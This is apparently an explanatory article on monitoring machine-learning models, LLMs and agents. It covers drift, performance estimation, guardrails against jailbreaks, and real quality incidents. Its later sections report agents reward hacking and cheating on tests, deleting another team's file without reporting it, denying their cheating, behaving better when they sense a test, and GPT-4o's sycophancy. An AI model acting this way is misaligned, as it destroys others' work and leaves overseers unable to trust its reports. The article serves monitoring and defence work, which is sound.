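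The obvious objection to watching outcomes is that they come late. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came, and called this the "number one problem". Huyen notes that customers usually have one to three months to dispute a card payment. A faulty fraud model could bankrupt a small business in that time. Made With ML also raises Visnjic's concern about waiting for performance to fall.

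Outcomes can also be misleading. Bernease Herman of WhyLabs said on Featureform's podcast that teams should not always trust their ground truth labels. For example, a shop that treats every ignored recommendation as a bad one will sometimes be wrong, because the customer may never have noticed it.

WhyLabs's platform supported both approaches, since it also tracked performance for customers who could supply ground truth. The loan example therefore counts only against monitoring inputs alone, which Visnjic did not recommend. But it does show that the early warning she promised is limited to problems that show up in the data.

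### Estimating performance without ground truth

NannyML's makers propose estimating how well a model is doing before the correct answers arrive. Their method for numerical predictions, Direct Loss Estimation, trains a second model on past cases with known outcomes to predict how large the first model's error will be for a given input. The program then combines the predicted errors for new inputs into an estimate of overall performance.

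A model that predicts delivery times might have been off in the past by an average of 20 minutes for rural addresses and 5 minutes for urban ones. With 20 percent rural addresses, the estimated average error is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 minutes. If the rural share rises to 40 percent, the estimate rises to 11 minutes. If it falls to 10 percent, the estimate falls to 6.5 minutes. A drift alert might go off in both cases, but the estimated error increases only in the first.

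The method works only if the errors of 20 and 5 minutes still hold. If roadworks double the delays in the city, urban predictions will get much worse, but the second model will keep predicting an error of 5 minutes until the team retrains it on new outcomes. The method misses the extra loan defaults for the same reason. Like a drift measure, it uses only the inputs and what the team knew in the past, so its answer doesn't change unless the distribution of the inputs does.

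Researchers state such assumptions openly. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists several earlier methods, including one that assumes only the inputs have shifted and another that assumes the distribution of correct answers is known. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states that estimation without ground truth is feasible only under additional constraints. NannyML therefore goes too far when it says that the lack of ground truth is "no longer valid" as an excuse for not tracking performance.

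The company's own tests also leave open whether its method can catch a real decline in performance. In the Tetouan data, the estimated error stayed close to the measured error, and the method raised no alert. But performance never fell below the acceptable level, so a method that could never raise an alert would have passed too. The test shows that the method can avoid false alerts, but testing whether it catches a real decline requires data that contains one.

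Some teams avoid the problem by paying people to supply the answers. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that building a system for labelling live data by hand had taken two to three years. A modest sample can be enough for monitoring. If a model is 90 percent accurate, checking 400 randomly chosen predictions will usually estimate its accuracy to within 3 percentage points. Hand labelling works when a person can determine the right answer today, as when a specialist can recognise a tumour in a photo. It doesn't work for predicting whether a new loan will be repaid, because nobody knows the answer yet.

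The competing approaches have since moved closer together. The method in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* estimates the change in performance and divides it among the inputs responsible, so an operator has an outcome to watch and knows which inputs to check first. In June 2025, Soda, which sells data quality checks, announced that it had bought NannyML. In *Soda has acquired ML monitoring startup NannyML*, Masschelein promised customers a single platform that would trace problems from incoming data to automated decisions. *Wrapping up the Soda launch week* (2025), by element61, a Soda partner, describes the plan as combining Soda's data checks with NannyML's performance estimates.

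## Language models and agents

Most of the debate about monitoring has concerned models that return a number or a category. A large language model (LLM) instead takes a written prompt and writes a response, and neither fits neatly into a table. The operator often has no training data to use as a baseline, because another company trained the model. WhyLabs' *Get Early Access to the First Purpose-Built Monitoring Solution for LLMs* said that the field had no standard way to evaluate these models' performance.

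### Turning text into metrics

In 2023 WhyLabs released LangKit, an open-source library that calculates metrics from each prompt and response. According to VentureBeat, these metrics cover sentiment, toxicity, topic, text quality, personal data and signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model break its rules). Each metric becomes a column of data that an operator can monitor like any other input, such as a customer's age. For example, if the share of a shop chatbot's responses that contain an email address rises from its usual 0.1 percent to 2 percent after an update, the operator gets an alert, and WhyLabs never has to store the conversations.

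The main alternative was to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The operator can then measure whether this week's texts lie in a different region from last week's. Visnjic thought this unsuitable for busy systems. She told VentureBeat that for those "you need to look at metrics", and that software should compare them with a baseline "with as much automation as possible". An operator who sees toxicity rise knows what has changed, but somebody has to study a plot or read the texts to interpret a shift in several hundred unnamed numbers.

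WhyLabs also objected that embeddings lose the context of the original text, but a metric such as a toxicity score of 0.8 reveals even less about what the user wrote. Metrics also cover only what somebody chose to measure. If customers start asking the shop's chatbot for tax advice, politely and in good English, the toxicity and text quality scores will not change, and a topic metric with a fixed list might classify the questions as "payments", but the embeddings would probably shift. WhyLabs' platform could monitor embeddings as well, so customers did not have to choose between the two.

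Visnjic also described customers who keep a "golden set" of prompts that their model should answer well. They rerun the set whenever they make a small change to the model or its instructions. The prompts stay the same, so any difference in the responses comes from the change or from chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. The causes are harder to separate in live monitoring, where a rise in unhelpful answers after an update may come from the update or from users asking harder questions.

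A golden set covers only the requests that somebody thought to include. If a change spoils the answers to 1 request in 500, a golden set of 200 prompts has about a 67 percent chance (0.998^200) of containing none of the affected requests, even if it is a fair sample of real requests. WhyLabs had criticised test prompts because they take work to write and do not show how a model behaves in use. A team can run the golden set before a release and monitor live conversations afterwards.

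### From alerts to guardrails

WhyLabs' *AI Observability is Dead, Long Live AI Observability!* (April 2024) announced a new product and called observability platforms "insufficient" for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. Visnjic explained in SiliconANGLE's *WhyLabs enhances real-time generative AI monitoring to forestall inaccurate and toxic outputs* (2024) that a company "cannot afford a five-minute delay" in learning of a jailbreak. WhyLabs now sold guardrails that checked each prompt and response in under 300 milliseconds and could replace a harmful response with a prepared message.

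Faster alerts alone would not have solved the problem, because one jailbreak among 100,000 prompts leaves nearly every average and quantile in a profile unchanged. Yet the response to that one prompt might give a customer's personal data to a stranger. To prevent this, the software has to check each response before the user sees it.

Guardrails also make mistakes. SiliconANGLE quoted Visnjic as promising 96 percent accuracy, while Help Net Security's *WhyLabs AI Control Center offers teams real-time control over their AI applications* gave 93 percent in its version of the same quotation. At either accuracy, a guardrail could raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the guardrail correctly classifies 96 percent of both attacks and harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it stops 96 of the 100 attacks but also blocks 3,996 harmless prompts, so about 98 percent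 of the prompts it blocks are harmless. At 93 percent accuracy, it would block almost 7,000 harmless prompts.

A guardrail that blocks a harmless prompt turns away a customer, whereas a false drift alert wastes an engineer's time. WhyLabs let its customers adjust the guardrails' sensitivity. At lower sensitivity, they block fewer harmless prompts but let more attacks through.

The revision was smaller than WhyLabs' headline suggests. In 2020 Visnjic had already told GeekWire that AI needed "gates and control levers" so that people could notice unwanted behaviour and "prevent it from affecting the customer experience". The 2024 product kept drift monitoring and included circuit breakers that stopped a batch of predictions when the data was faulty. Its guardrails applied the same idea to individual responses.

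Attackers were a newer concern. Errors in data such as zip codes aren't designed to get past a monitor, but someone attempting a jailbreak can keep rewording the prompt until it works. WhyLabs recommended retuning the guardrails on the prompts they had flagged or blocked, which helps only with attacks that somebody has noticed.

### Two declines in Claude's answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of two episodes in which Claude kept answering while the answers got worse. In one, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's responses in August 2025. Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Some requests went to the wrong servers, some responses contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality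 drop*. In the worst hour, faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The decline in output quality began in early August. More than a month later, on September 12, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that engineers had found the causes and put fixes in place. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. The bugs were intermittent, and at first their effects looked like normal variation. An evaluation can easily miss such a fault if most of its requests happen to reach healthy servers.

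This episode supports Visnjic's warning about silent failures and her advice to watch outputs. Counting unexpected characters in the responses might have exposed one of the bugs quickly. But the episode does not support her claim about where failures begin, because the fault lay in Anthropic's servers and software rather than in the prompts. It looks more like the ordinary software outages that made up most of Google's count.

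The second episode fits her argument better. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes to products including Claude Code, a coding agent.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude repeated itself and lost track of its work |
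| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | The quality of the code fell |

The software normally sends Claude its earlier reasoning with each new request. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when users came back after more than an hour, to save them money. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, so Claude continued the task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

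As in the zip code example, a programmer's mistake reached the model as faulty input. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Visnjic's method might have been quicker. Monitoring how much earlier reasoning each request contained should have revealed a sharp drop, if the operator tracked previously idle sessions separately.

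The instruction to write less shows that a fixed test set can miss problems. It limited Claude's text between tool calls to 25 words and passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation only after it used a broader set. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It said users' feedback allowed it to find and fix the problems, although in early March it had struggled to tell their complaints from the usual variation.

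### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the model. During training, a model becomes more likely to produce responses that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

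This failure did not require drift in what users asked, so comparing live prompts with a baseline would not have detected it. It could still be called a data problem because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, although those ratings could be accurate records of what people clicked.

OpenAI's pre-release tests also missed it. The evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". Common metrics could even have been misleading, since flattering answers may raise the sentiment score and get more thumbs-ups.

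Watching live use worked better. OpenAI spent two days studying early use and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it knew that something was wrong. This supports Visnjic's case for monitoring a model after release, though in this case people had to interpret complaints about a quality that OpenAI had no release test for.

### Agents that cheat

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Some agents pass the check on a task while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, including tests for this behaviour. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

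Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

If the models face the same scenarios, differences in the task data cannot explain a gap this large. The gap must come from the models and how their makers trained them. Visnjic's claim that most issues begin in the data could apply to these failures only if "data" included everything that shaped a model in training.

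The exact rates are less certain than the gap between the highest and lowest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A company's own tasks may also offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's.

Agents also misbehave outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports, including 622 of destructive actions and 217 of reward hacking. The reports are unverified public posts that a language model sorted into categories, so they are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

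The data that reaches an agent can make cheating much more common. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when the record was empty and gave agents no example to copy, 33 percent cheated in the first round if they knew that work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable.

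Labelling the cheat as rejected gave little protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The next agent takes the shared record as input data, so a cheat in the record is a data fault. An alert may come too late, because other agents may already have read the entry. A guardrail that keeps the cheat out of the record should work better.

### Observability for agents

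Observability tools for agents record traces, which list the steps of a run in order, including the prompt, any documents the software looked up, each tool call and its result, and the final response. Some tools also score the output. In September 2025 Monte Carlo, a company that sells data monitoring, launched one that records prompts, responses, delays and errors. A second language model, known as a judge, scores the responses against criteria the customer can set, according to SiliconANGLE's *Monte Carlo debuts a universal observability tool for AI inputs and outputs* (2025).

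The distribution of a few metrics is not enough to catch a failure like the agent deleting the other team's file. The agent could have freed a normal amount of space in a normal time and ended with a polite message, so a profile of 1,000 such runs would show nothing unusual. The trace would contain the command that deleted the file. Traces are less private, however, because they usually keep the raw text that LangKit was designed to leave with the customer.

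Even a direct measure of success can mislead. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt, and audited all 1,518 traces. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating, so an operator who tracked the pass rate alone would have overestimated their performance by more than half. The strictest prompt, which included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating but did not stop it.

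Asking an agent what it did cannot replace reading its trace. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Tests can also make an agent look more honest than it is in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If other tests confirm the result, a golden set will be a weaker guide to live behaviour for models that respond to signs of testing.

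*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a stronger reason to record everything. It collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

But a person or program still has to read the traces correctly. When the US standards agency NIST searched old test transcripts for cheating, people confirmed each case its software found, but the agency warned that the software could have missed others. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspectors and judge models can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in test tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. An operator cannot do the same for live work, where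 nobody knows in advance which shortcuts exist.

Visnjic's original method is still useful once a judge has scored the traces, because the scores form a column like any other. If the judge usually flags 1 percent of runs and flags 4 percent today, the operator gets an alert and can read the flagged traces. A new version of the judge could cause the same jump, so the operator should run the judge on a fixed set of old traces and check that the scores have not changed.
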